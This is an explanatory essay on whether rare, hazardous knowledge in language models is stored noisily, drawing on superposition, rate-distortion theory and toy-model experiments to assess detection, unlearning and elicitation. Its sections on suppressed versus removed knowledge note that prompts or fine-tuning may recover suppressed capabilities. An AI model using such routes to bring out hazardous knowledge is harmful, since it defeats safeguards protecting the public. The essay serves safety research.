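# Are rare but dangerous capabilities stored noisily in neural networks, and what follows for detecting and removing them?

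## What is being claimed about rare, dangerous knowledge?

A large language model is a neural network that learns facts and skills by training to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Some of what it learns may be hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that would materially help someone cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons. One argument, rooted in information theory, is that a network should store such knowledge badly. A network has limited capacity, training uses that capacity for whatever reduces prediction error most, and weapons expertise helps predict very little text. That expertise should therefore be missing, or else more error-prone and more mixed up with other knowledge than grammar or the capital of France. Developers who want to find, delete or test for hazardous knowledge would then face a different problem from the one they face with common knowledge.

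### The four steps

The argument has four steps, and each of them could turn out to be false.

1. A network stores things with a fidelity that rises with their *loss contribution*: how often training text calls for a thing, times how much prediction error (the "loss") it saves on each occasion.
2. Hazardous knowledge has a small loss contribution.
3. The network therefore stores hazardous knowledge with high interference from other knowledge.
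4. That interference changes how well people can detect the knowledge, remove it and bring it out in tests.

Step 1 is about networks in general and doesn't depend on whether the knowledge is dangerous. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats the dimensions of a layer as a limited resource and examines how a network with the lowest possible loss would divide them. Roughly, each item's share grows until a further increase would reduce the loss more if it went to another item, and some items get no share. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) describes the same allocation using rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that gives the fewest bits needed to store a source with a given amount of error (distortion). The step fails if training stops well short of the best allocation,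 or if the network has room to spare. It also depends on which resource is scarce. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates seven quantities that researchers have all called "capacity". The two that matter most for rare knowledge are the dimensions of a layer and the number of bits the weights can hold, and a network can be short of one without being short of the other.

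Step 2 is a claim about text, and it needs scrutiny. Most rare knowledge is harmless, such as the birthday of a minor footballer, and some knowledge with dangerous uses is common in textbooks. An experiment on obscure facts therefore applies to hazardous knowledge only if step 2 holds. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* warns that models may combine seemingly harmless information for harmful purposes. If a dangerous procedure requires only ordinary microbiology and ordinary planning, learning its parts may lower the loss a great deal even if the whole procedure rarely appears in print.

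Rare, dangerous knowledge is also hard to measure. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) tests for hazardous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions are a proxy by design because they exclude sensitive and export-controlled material, which includes some of the knowledge to which the argument should apply best.

### Three features in two dimensions

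Step 3 is easier to follow with a geometric picture. Each layer of a network turns a text into a list of numbers, its *activations*, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the picture that most later work builds on, in which a network represents each feature as a *direction* in the space of activations, and the point for a text is the sum of the directions of the features present. To read off a feature, one measures how far the point lies along its direction.

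Take a layer with only two dimensions and three features, each either present (1) or absent (0). Let "in French" point along (1, 0) and "about money" along (0, 1). These two are at right angles, so reading one picks up nothing from the other. A plane has no room for a third direction at right angles to both, so "about viruses" has to overlap with something. Let it point away from the other two, along (−0.71, −0.71). The layer now represents more features than it has dimensions, which is *superposition*, and the unwanted signal that one feature's readout picks up from the others is *interference*. In the decomposition that Shi and colleagues use, with directions of length one and no other source of error, the readout of feature *i* is

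readout of *i* = *f*ᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ) *f*ⱼ

where *f* is a feature's value, *w* its direction, and the product *w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ the overlap between two directions. The overlap between viruses and either of the other features is −0.71.

On a French text about neither money nor viruses, the virus readout is −0.71 when it should be 0. This error does no harm if the next step in the network is a ReLU, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero. This filtering is why superposition can be useful. As long as features rarely occur together, the network can represent an extra one with little added error. But when a French text is about viruses, the virus readout drops from 1 to 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. If the text is also about money, the sum falls below zero and the ReLU returns 0, the same result as for a text that isn't about viruses.

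Because the overlap is mutual, the French readout also drops to 0.29 in that French text about viruses. But interference affects a much larger share of virus texts than of French texts. To illustrate step 3, suppose that French and money each appear in one text in ten, viruses appear in one in ten thousand, and all three are independent. Then 19% of virus texts also contain French or money and give a corrupted virus reading, while only one French text in ten thousand gives a corrupted French reading. Those corrupted virus texts make up about two in every hundred thousand texts overall, so fixing them would do very little to reduce the training loss.

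However, the readout is perfect on the other 81% of virus texts. Someone who wants the virus knowledge and can choose the prompt will ask in English and not mention money. A model can therefore perform very well on a well-chosen question even when interference is heavy on average over natural text.

Some also dispute that trained networks look like this at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that a network with too little capacity represents coarser concepts instead of combining unrelated ones. If so, it would represent a scarcely documented pathogen much like pathogens in general. Fidelity would still be low, so steps 1 and 2 could hold, but the mechanism in step 3 would be wrong.

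### Detecting, removing and drawing out

Step 4 depends on what people do to a model from outside. To detect a feature, a researcher can train a *probe*, a small classifier, on the model's activations for texts already labelled as having the property or not. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its training rewards low average reconstruction error, and learning a direction that hardly ever appears barely reduces that average.

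Chris Olah raised that last point in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), where he compared very rare features to dark matter. He suggested that they might be the vast majority of a network's features, and that those below some frequency might be impossible to resolve in practice. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) extended the concern to rare concepts that matter for safety. Both concerns are about a tool having too few examples to work with, and would apply even if the network stored every rare feature perfectly, so they support step 4's conclusion about detection but not step 3.

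*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge (the *forget set*) and keeps the rest (the *retain set*). *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) points out that an update to one direction may disturb another, so overlap puts the retain set at risk. In the plane above, erasing everything that lies along the virus direction would cut the French readout on an ordinary French text from 1 to 0.5. This kind of loss is called *collateral damage*. *Entanglement* is a broader term for the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share representations or weights. Anthropic, discussing an access-control method called GRAM, raises the possibility that no method can cleanly separate some dual-use capabilities from general knowledge. But faint, seldom-used knowledge might equally be the easiest to remove. As stated, step 4 predicts that removal will go differently,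 but not whether it will be easier or harder.

*Elicitation* is an evaluator's attempt to bring out a model's full ability by careful prompting, sampling many answers or further training (*fine-tuning*). It often targets a *latent capability*, one that the model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. Interference should make answers less dependable, which lowers both the model's score on a safety test and its usefulness to an attacker. The danger is that the knowledge could be clear enough for a determined user to exploit but too faint for the evaluator to notice. Steps 1 to 3 do not guarantee that this will happen, so one has to check for it separately.

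### One wrong answer, four possible causes

If an evaluator asks a model for a detail of a dangerous procedure and gets no useful answer, the model's weights could be in any of four conditions.

| Condition | What the weights hold | What might produce the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing specific to the fact | New information, or deduction from other facts |
| Low fidelity | A partial or distorted trace | Many samples, if the right answer has a slight edge |
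| Hard to recall | An accurate record | Other wording, the original context, or time to reason |
| Suppressed by later training | An accurate record, plus a learned tendency not to use it | A prompt that gets round the tendency, or fine-tuning that undoes it |

Whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or has only had it suppressed by later training matters greatly for safety, because anyone with a copy of the weights may be able to recover suppressed knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, make the same distinction when they ask whether an unlearning method removes hazardous knowledge or hides it.

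The best available definitions for distinguishing missing knowledge from poor recall come from work on ordinary Wikipedia facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate *encoding* (the fact is in the weights) from *recall* (the model can produce it when asked). They count a fact as encoded if the model, after reading the original passage up to that point, can supply the fact either by completing the sentence or by answering a question put in its place. To count as knowing the fact, the model has to correctly answer four differently worded questions, two of which run in reverse. For example, Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that has encoded this fact may be able to say where Oasis first played but still fail to say which famous band first played at the Boardwalk.

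This scheme would need changes before anyone could use it on hazardous knowledge. A model passes a task if it is right in more than half of the gradable responses, usually out of eight. A model that gets a fact right three times in eight on both encoding tasks is therefore grouped with a model that has never encountered it, so the scheme does not separate low-fidelity knowledge from absent knowledge. Refusals are a bigger problem, because the grading excludes responses in which the model does not attempt an answer. That is sensible for trivia, but on weapons questions a refusal may hide knowledge that an evaluator needs to detect. Calderon and colleagues also allow for a model that has not encoded a fact but works it out by reasoning from others. If a model could do this for a dangerous procedure, deleting the fact would leave the ability in place.

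### Four meanings of "noisy"

People who say a network stores something noisily may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

One sense is the overlap of directions in activation space, as in the example of French, money and viruses. Step 3 relies on this sense, which describes what happens inside a layer while the network processes a particular text.

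Another claim concerns the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A *low-curvature direction* is a way of changing the weights (not the activations) that barely affects the average loss over the training data. Rarity alone can produce one. Suppose the network uses some fact on a fraction *p* of its training texts, and a shift of size ε in the weights raises the loss on those texts by ½*c*ε² without affecting the others. The average loss then rises by only ½*pc*ε². If *p* is one in a million, the curvature of the average loss is a millionth of *c*, however large *c* is. Judged by average loss, the direction looks like disposable noise, even though the fact may be stored intact and without overlap.

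"Noisy" can also describe behaviour, as when a model answers the same question correctly only four times out of ten. Interference could cause this, but the model might also store the fact accurately and fail to retrieve it when the question is worded that way. The errors could also come from the randomness that developers deliberately add when a model picks its words. Erratic answers about an obscure person are therefore weak evidence about the geometry of any layer.

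The remaining sense of "noisy" is that a measuring tool picks up only a weak signal, which may be the tool's fault. A researcher with twenty labelled examples will train a poor probe on almost any feature. Even unlimited examples may not help if the probe has the wrong form. Shi and colleagues analyze a layer with a single dimension that holds two features, one as +1 and the other as −1. A readout that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both almost perfectly when the features are rare, since it errs only if they appear together. The best linear readout never accounts for more than half of the variation in either feature, because it cannot give the same output when only the other feature is present as when neither is. Most probes are linear, so a probe can score poorly on a feature that the network itself reads easily.

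## How should limited capacity be divided between common and rare features?

To make step 1 precise, we need to work out how faithfully a network would store each feature if it divided its capacity as well as possible, and at what point it would stop storing a feature at all. The answer depends on whether bits or dimensions are scarce, and on how the loss penalizes errors. It applies to all rare knowledge, whether or not it is dangerous.

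### A budget of bits

Suppose a network has to store one number, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a variance of 1. With no bits to spend, the best it can do is guess the average every time. The mean squared error, which serves as the distortion *D*, is then 1. For this kind of number, the *rate-distortion function* (the fewest bits for a given distortion) is

*R*(*D*) = ½ log₂(1/*D*), for *D* between 0 and 1

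One bit therefore reduces the distortion to 1/4, and a second reduces it to 1/16. The first bit removes 0.75 of distortion and the second less than 0.19. Because returns diminish in this way, there is reason to spread a budget over several features instead of storing one very precisely.

The formula allows fractions of a bit because it describes an average over many numbers encoded jointly. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Elements of Information Theory*, explain that describing two independent numbers together is simpler than describing them separately at the same distortion. An efficient code may therefore mix unrelated facts, which matters if someone later wants to remove one of them.

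Now let there be many independent features of this kind. A text calls for feature *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and the loss then includes the squared error in whatever the network has stored for it. The task is to minimise Σ *p*ᵢ*D*ᵢ while the bits add up to a fixed budget. Giving a tiny extra amount of budget to feature *i* lowers the loss in proportion to *p*ᵢ*D*ᵢ. If that product were larger for one stored feature than for another, moving bits towards the larger one would lower the loss. At the optimum the product therefore has the same value θ for every stored feature. Since no distortion needs to exceed 1, this gives

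*D*ᵢ = min(1, θ/*p*ᵢ)

A feature whose frequency *p*ᵢ is above a threshold θ gets ½ log₂(*p*ᵢ/θ) bits, and a feature below θ gets none. The total bit budget determines θ. If features differ in how much loss they save per occurrence, each feature's loss contribution replaces *p*ᵢ.

This is a weighted form of a standard result called *reverse water-filling*. Lecture slides from Linköping University derive the usual version, in which features differ in variance instead of frequency, and those with variance below a common "water level" get no bits. Setting the variance of feature *i* to *p*ᵢ turns the usual problem into this one. *An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (2022) proves a theorem with weighted water levels for a more general setting.

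The table gives the best achievable distortion at four budgets for each of four features, which appear in one text in ten, one in a hundred, one in a thousand and one in ten thousand.

| Total budget | θ | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 bits | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6.5 bits | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10.0 bits | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
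| 12.0 bits | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

With a budget of 6.5 bits, the three more common features get about 3.8, 2.2 and 0.5 bits, and the rarest gets none. Moving the half bit from the third feature to the rarest would increase the loss from the third by 0.0005 and reduce the loss from the rarest by only 0.00005. The rarest feature gets no bits until the budget reaches about 10 bits. *Analog-to-Digital Compression* (2018) describes the same property in ordinary water-filling, where a small budget leaves the lowest-variance components with no bits.

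The theory therefore predicts noisy storage only for features whose frequency is between θ and 10θ. More frequent features have a distortion below 0.1, and less frequent ones are absent rather than noisy. A larger budget moves this range towards rarer features without widening it, so a fact could be missing from a small model, noisy in a medium one and clear in a large one.

A tenfold range of frequencies could hold many features. If the *r*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/*r*, as is roughly true of words, then nine in ten of the features that get any bits fall within that range.

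### A budget of dimensions

Interference between directions depends on dimensions, not bits. Scherlis and colleagues define the capacity that a layer gives to feature *i* as

*C*ᵢ = (*w*ᵢ · *w*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)²

where *w* is a feature's direction and the sum includes the feature itself. Capacity runs from 0 to 1 and amounts to the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. In the earlier example of a plane with three features, "in French" and "about money" have capacities of 0.67 each and "about viruses" has 0.5. These add up to 1.83, and the total can never exceed the number of dimensions, which is 2. Turning the three directions so that they lie 120 degrees apart would give each feature 0.67 and use the plane fully.

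The standard way to divide a network's *N* dimensions between features is to minimise the loss plus a penalty λ(Σ*C*ᵢ − *N*), where the multiplier λ is the amount each unit of capacity adds to the penalty. At the minimum, a little more capacity would lower the loss at the same rate, λ, for every partly represented feature. A feature gets no capacity if adding the first small amount would lower the loss at a rate below λ, and it gets a whole dimension if the rate is still above λ when that dimension is nearly full. The same reasoning fixed θ above. It also appears in *Rate-Distortion Bounds for Heterogeneous Random Fields on Finite Lattices* (2026), where the best split of a distortion budget between regions equalises their marginal savings.

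To derive this rule, Scherlis and colleagues assume only that more capacity never raises the loss and that every permitted division can be achieved by some arrangement of directions. If each extra unit of capacity given to a feature reduces the loss by less than the one before, features are partially represented and share dimensions. If each unit reduces it by more, every feature gets a capacity of either 0 or 1, and there is no superposition.

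To get actual numbers, they solve a small model in which a network must compute a weighted sum of squares, *y* = Σ *v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ², with fewer neurons than features. The weight *v*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. The features are independent, with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and the same *kurtosis* *k*, the average of *x*⁴. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian feature and higher for one that is usually absent and occasionally large. Writing *n*ᵢ for the squared length of a feature's direction, the expected loss is

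*L* = (*k* − 1) Σ (*n*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)² + 2 Σ *n*ᵢ² (1/*C*ᵢ − 1)

The first term penalises representing a feature at the wrong strength, and the second is the cost of interference. The marginal value of capacity works out as 2(*n*ᵢ/*C*ᵢ)², so the ratio *n*ᵢ/*C*ᵢ must be the same for all partly represented features. Scherlis and colleagues reuse the letter λ for this ratio. Setting the derivative with respect to *n*ᵢ to zero and substituting *n*ᵢ = λ*C*ᵢ gives, for *k* above 3,

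*C*ᵢ = [(*k* − 1)*v*ᵢ/λ − 2] / (*k* − 3), cut off at 0 and 1

With *k* = 13 and λ = 1, this is 1.2*v*ᵢ − 0.2. Features with importances of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 get capacities of 1, 0.4, 0.04 and 0 (other features would take up the rest of the layer). Capacity equals the squared correlation between a feature's true value and its linear readout, so the third feature accounts for only 4% of the variance in its readout. Features with importances between 1/6 and 1 again form a noisy band. With a kurtosis of 3 or less, the band disappears and the *N* most important features each get their own dimension.

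The model doesn't fully capture rarity, however, because it lets only importance vary between features, while rarity changes both importance and kurtosis. If a feature appears with probability *p* and has a fixed effect *a* whenever it appears, then after rescaling to a variance of 1, its importance *v* is *ap*, which falls as the feature gets rarer, and its kurtosis *k* is κ/*p*, which rises (κ is the kurtosis of its strength when present). The derivation still works if each feature has its own kurtosis. For small *p*, the product (*k* − 1)*v* is then about *a*κ, which doesn't depend on *p*. A feature gets no capacity only if half that product is below λ, so rarity alone shrinks a feature's capacity in proportion to *p* but never to zero.

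A rare feature seldom helps, but it also seldom interferes, because its direction disturbs other features only when it is active. A stored fact, by contrast, takes up bits in the weights whether or not any text ever uses it. A shortage of bits therefore excludes rare knowledge much more firmly than a shortage of dimensions does. In this model, a layer might keep a direction for a rarely mentioned toxin while the weights hold hardly any facts about it. Experiments on the geometry of trained toy models can test whether gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights during training, produces such arrangements.

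### Superposition as lossy compression

Bereska and colleagues try to combine the two budgets. They treat a layer as a communication channel and ask how little information about the input it could carry while keeping the task error below a given level. On this view, superposition is compression beyond the point where the channel can carry everything without interference.

One way to measure superposition in a layer is to train a sparse autoencoder on it and compute each dictionary feature's share *q*ᵢ of the total activation. The number of "effective features", *F* = exp(−Σ *q*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ), is how many equally active features would have the same entropy. Dividing *F* by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition, and a value above 1 means lossy compression. On 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values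 taken directly from the weights.

This measure is useful for describing a crowded layer, but it reveals little about rare features. If the four features from the water-filling example have activation in proportion to their frequencies, *F* is 1.43. Deleting the rarest one only lowers *F* to 1.42. In a layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, Bereska and colleagues found 21,000 active dictionary features but only 5,600 effective ones, because the measure gives little weight to features that rarely fire. The step from bits to neurons is also not rigorous, because a single neuron with unlimited precision could in principle carry any number of bits. The number of neurons limits information only if something else, such as noise, limits precision.

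Their experiments on sorting and reversing short sequences do support one part of the theory. As they narrowed these networks, the measure rose to about 1 and stopped. Narrowing them further reduced the number of effective features and eventually ruined performance. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the features in such tasks are active on most inputs, so interference would constantly do damage. That fits the quadratic model, in which only features with high kurtosis share dimensions. A shortage of dimensions produces noisy storage only if the features are also sparse.

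### Facts are not Gaussian

A microbe's incubation time might be somewhat wrong and still useful, but many facts are simply right or wrong. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, consider questions that each have *K* equally likely answers, with no pattern that would let a learner work out one from another. If *D* is now the chance of a wrong answer, the rate-distortion function becomes

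*R*(*D*) = log₂*K* − *h*(*D*) − *D* log₂(*K* − 1)

where *h*(*D*) = −*D* log₂*D* − (1 − *D*) log₂(1 − *D*). With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes 3.32 bits per fact, and guessing, which is wrong 90% of the time, takes none. Let δ(*b*) be the lowest error possible with *b* bits per fact. If training covers a share *s* of all the questions and spends *b* bits on each fact it covers, the theorem gives

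error ≥ *s* δ(*b*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − 1/*K*)

The first term comes from facts the learner saw but compressed too far, and the second from facts it never saw. For example, 160 bits spread over 50 facts allow an error of 1.1% on those facts, but the same bits spread over 500 facts lead to an error of at least 65%.

A learner with 160 bits could instead store 48 facts perfectly and ignore the others. That would give it about 43 more right answers than guessing. By this measure of error, it does better to store all 500 facts noisily, which gives it about 123 more right answers than guessing.

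The theorem treats every question as equally likely, so it does not rank rare facts against common ones. Adding frequencies as in the Gaussian case is straightforward. Minimising Σ *p*ᵢ*D*ᵢ at a fixed number of bits gives

*D*ᵢ = (*K* − 1) / (*K* − 1 + 2^(*p*ᵢ/τ))

where τ depends on the budget. There is no longer a sharp cut-off, but in practice the result is similar. With ten answers, the four frequencies from before and τ = 0.0003, the two most frequent facts come out practically perfect, the third is wrong 47% of the time and the rarest 88%, against 90% for guessing. Out of about 7.5 bits in all, the rarest fact gets 0.004.

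Language models, however, are trained to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the actual next word, rather than squared error or the share of wrong answers. Under that loss, each bit of information about an answer saves exactly one bit of loss each time a text calls for that answer, so later bits are worth as much as the first. The best plan is therefore to store facts completely, in order of frequency, until capacity runs out, and to store nothing about the rest. For unrelated facts with a few discrete answers, an ideal language model should then show a sharp boundary between known and unknown facts, with no noisy band between them except where facts tie at the cut-off. Noisy storage of rare facts would have to come from something else, such as imperfect training or interference between directions.

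Wang and colleagues also tested what crowding does to real models. They taught Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, random pairings of invented names with digits. They trained only an *adapter*, a small add-on to weights that stay fixed, and varied its size. With the largest adapter, the model got 3% of 2,048 facts wrong, 10.5% of 8,192 and 71% of 28,672. With the smallest, it got 70% of 8,192 wrong. Every fact appeared equally often in training, so these results are evidence about crowding, not rarity. The model may also have stored some of the facts it got wrong but failed to recall them. In a different model that had learned 8,192 such facts, the error rate was 33% on direct questions and 57% on paraphrased ones.

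The theorem generously assumes that the learner knows which questions it has answers to without using any memory to store this. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) study how much memory a model needs to recognise true claims among a vastly larger number of plausible false ones. The model gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1, and the loss is logarithmic. They prove that the strategy using the least memory for a given loss gives every true fact the same high confidence. It gives most false claims a confidence of zero, but gives a fraction *q* of them the same confidence as the facts. This takes log₂(1/*q*) bits per fact. With 10 bits per fact the model accepts about one false claim in a thousand, and with 3 bits it accepts one in eight. Because these false claims have the same confidence as the facts, no confidence threshold can filter them out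 without also filtering out the facts.

If this carries over to language models, a model without enough capacity to store an obscure subject accurately would label true statements about it as true, but would also label some false ones as true with equal confidence. An evaluator who tested it only on true statements would overestimate its knowledge.

Guo and Li found roughly this pattern in small networks trained to recognise 15,145 random strings. They measured the information used by the gap between the networks' scores for listed and unlisted strings, and found it was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the losses reached. When they fine-tuned a language model on real book numbers (ISBNs) and on random ones, the excess was 14 to 22%. The theorem gives all facts equal weight and assumes the model cannot reason from one fact to another, but differences in weight and reasoning between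 facts both matter for dangerous knowledge.

### Where real training may depart from the theory

These results all describe the best possible use of capacity, which training may not find. The experiment by Wang and colleagues allows a rough check. By their formula, recalling 8,192 facts with an error of 10.5% takes at least 20,500 bits, so the largest adapter could evidently hold that much. Spread evenly over 28,672 facts, 20,500 bits should allow an error of about 51%. The measured error was 71%, which corresponds to only about 5,700 bits. The overloaded adapter therefore stored less in total than the same adapter did when it had fewer facts to learn, so it was not compressing them optimally. Rare facts in a large model could suffer from similar failures, which no allocation formula would predict.

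A second assumption that doesn't hold for real knowledge is that features are independent. *On the Gaussian-Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function for Vector Sources with Individual Distortion Constraints* (2026) describes the standard way to handle correlated Gaussian features: rotate them into independent combinations, then apply water-filling to those. Correlation can make a large difference for rare features. Suppose the feature that appears in one text in ten thousand has a correlation of 0.9 with the one that appears in one text in ten. At a budget of 6.5 bits, the rare feature gets no bits of its own, but a network could still estimate it from the common feature with a distortion of about 0.19 instead of 1.

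Discrete facts behave similarly. When Wang and colleagues made each group of ten questions depend on one fact, the error on 8,192 questions fell from 45% to 9%. By the same logic, a network short of capacity would lose an arbitrary detail, such as a catalogue number, well before it lost a procedure that follows largely from textbook principles.

Finally, the theory assumes that lowering the loss is the only pressure on the weights. Developers also use techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training data, and Guo and Li argue that these make it especially hard to store rare facts that follow no pattern. Language and reasoning also take up capacity, and a network tends to learn them first because they lower the loss more. *Dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training, cut the number of effective features by up to half in experiments by Bereska and colleagues,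 possibly because the networks had to store each remaining feature redundantly. These pressures would mean that a fact has to appear more often in the training data before it is worth storing.

Later training can increase the capacity given to rare features. Guo and Li expect extra fine-tuning on patternless facts to increase the share of a model's memory used for them. In the water-filling model, if θ stays the same, a feature already above the cut-off gains 1.66 bits when it becomes ten times as frequent, and its distortion falls tenfold. Frequency in the original web text may therefore be a poor guide to what a model has stored once a developer has trained it further on specialist biology.

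## Do rare features get more interference inside a network?

The allocation rules describe how a perfect optimiser would divide a layer's dimensions among features. Researchers mostly test whether gradient descent does something similar by training toy networks on invented features, because they then know exactly which features are present in each input. These features don't represent anything, hazardous or not, so the experiments can only test step 3 as a claim about rarity.

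### Two features, one dimension

The usual toy network is the one that Elhage and colleagues introduced. Its input *x* is a list of feature values, mostly zeros. A matrix *W* compresses the list into fewer numbers, the same matrix expands it again, and a ReLU cleans up the result:

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is one feature's direction, and *b* contains a constant for each feature, called a *bias*, which acts as a threshold when negative. Training minimises the squared difference between *x*′ and *x*, weighted by each feature's importance.

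When a network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, the number it stored depended on how often the features were absent. When they were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. With each feature absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues also drew a phase diagram showing what happens to one extra feature as its relative importance and the frequency of all the features vary. The network either leaves out the extra feature, gives it its own dimension or stores it in superposition, and it switches abruptly between these outcomes.

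A small calculation shows where such a boundary comes from. Take one dimension and two independent features, each present with probability *p* and with a strength anywhere between 0 and 1. The first has importance 1 and the second has importance *I*, which is less than 1. If the network drops the second feature, the loss is *I*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4). If it points the two in opposite directions, the ReLU removes every error except when both are present, and the loss is *p*²(1 + *I*)/6. With directions of length one and no thresholds, sharing is better when

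*p* < 4*I*/(2 + 5*I*)

For equally important features, that means any frequency below 57%. If the second feature is only a tenth as important, the limit is 16%.

When features are rare, sharing adds little error relative to the benefit of keeping them. The benefit of keeping a feature is roughly proportional to *p*, the probability that it is active, while the error from collisions is proportional to *p*². If two features each go from appearing in one input in a hundred to one in a thousand, the benefit falls tenfold and the error a hundredfold. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses the same comparison to show that a network with rare, independent features always does better with some superposition than with none.

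The comparison changes if only the second feature becomes rarer. Collisions then have probability *p*₁*p*₂, so the loss they cause and the benefit of keeping the second feature both fall in proportion to *p*₂. As in the quadratic model, *p*₂ nearly cancels out, and the trade-off depends mainly on how often the first feature appears. Relative to its benefit, storing a rare feature therefore adds little loss alongside another rare feature and more alongside a common one. The five features in the pentagon experiment were all equally frequent, so that experiment can't show how well a layer full of common features stores a rare one.

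### Ten thousand features

Guo and colleagues scaled the toy network up to 10,000 equally important features, each with a strength between 0 and 2 when present. They trained each network for 30,000 steps on freshly generated inputs. The two quantities they varied most were the width *m* (the number of dimensions) and *Ē*, the average number of features present in an input. To count how many features a network represented, they used

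*r* = (Σ *s*ᵢ²)² / Σ *s*ᵢ⁴

where *s*ᵢ is the length of feature *i*'s direction. If *k* directions have the same length and the rest have length zero, *r* equals *k*.

They began with features that were all equally frequent. Narrow networks represented some of these features and dropped other, statistically identical ones. The represented features had directions of substantial length, while the dropped features had directions with lengths near zero. Even then, the number of represented features, *r*, was always larger than the width, *m*, so the represented features were in superposition. As the width increased, the share of features represented rose smoothly until, at a *critical width* *m**, every feature had a direction of about the same length.

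This happens because each feature can cost the network in two ways. A dropped feature adds a fixed error every time it appears, whatever the width. A represented feature picks up interference from the others present, which grows with *Ē* and shrinks with *m*. Balancing the two gives

*m** ~ *Ē* log(*n*/*Ē*)

where *n* is the total number of features. With 50 of 10,000 features present on average, the approximate formula gives a critical width of about 265, and the trained networks were fully in the second regime by a width of 350. Below the critical width, the dropped features dominate the loss, which hardly depends on *m*. Well above it, doubling the width halves the loss.

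The logarithm comes from false alarms. In the two-feature case, all interference was negative and the ReLU removed it. With thousands of overlapping directions, some interference is positive, so each feature needs a negative bias to keep its readout at zero when it is absent. A feature that appears in one input in a thousand has 999 chances of a false alarm for each real appearance. The rarer the feature, the stricter its threshold has to be, and a stricter threshold also lowers the readout when the feature is present.

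Guo and colleagues then made the frequencies uneven by setting *p*ᵢ proportional to *i*^(−ε), a power law in which a larger ε means greater inequality. Narrow networks were more likely to represent the frequent features, and the rarest were the last to be represented as the width increased. Greater inequality raised the critical width but lowered the loss. So a layer that is too narrow will probably omit a rare feature rather than store it noisily, much as the water-filling model predicted when few bits are available. Step 3 only applies to layers wide enough to represent the feature but too narrow to prevent interference with it.

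It's unclear whether language models are above or below the critical width. Guo and colleagues point to earlier work in which the loss of open language models fell in inverse proportion to width, as it does above the critical width. They also cite an experiment in which narrow models trained to imitate a larger one stopped improving, apparently because they had discarded some features. Both results concern average loss, which would barely depend on whether the rarest features were represented.

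### The rare feature's share

Above the critical width, the question is how much of the layer each feature gets. Guo and colleagues measure this with a *leverage score*,

*h*ᵢ = *w*ᵢᵀ(*W̃W̃*ᵀ)⁻¹*w*ᵢ / *s*ᵢ²

where *w*ᵢ is the feature's direction and *W̃* holds all the represented directions, rescaled to length one. Like the capacity that Scherlis and colleagues define, the score can be read as the fraction of a dimension that feature *i* occupies, and the scores of all features add up to *m*. When there are many more features than dimensions and their frequencies are similar, the squared overlaps between a feature and all the others add up to about 1/*h*ᵢ, and the variance of the interference on it is proportional to 1/*h*ᵢ as well.

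Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, ten of which are present on average. The mean *h* is 0.1, so a typical feature's squared overlaps add up to about 10. If all directions have length one, the interference has a variance of 0.013 and a standard deviation of 0.12, while the average signal is 1. For a feature with an *h* of 0.05, the squared overlaps add up to about 20 and the variance doubles to 0.027. The standard deviation rises to 0.16, which is still small next to the signal.

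According to their theory, more frequent features have a higher *h* and so get less interference. A rarer feature makes up for some of its disadvantage with a longer direction and a stricter threshold, and trained networks showed both trends. A longer direction helps because the network uses it both to write the feature and to read it, so making the direction 10% longer strengthens the feature's own signal by 21% but the interference by only 10%.

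This model therefore predicts that a network will miss some faint appearances of a rare feature but register strong ones. For the same level of interference, the equation gives a best threshold of about 2.8 standard deviations for a feature that appears in one input in a thousand, and about 4.4 for one in a million. In the layer above, with the matching increases in length, the network would miss roughly the faintest 13% of the first feature's appearances and 18% of the second's, and slightly overstate the strongest appearances of both. It could miss a passing mention of a rare subject but clearly register a text devoted to it.

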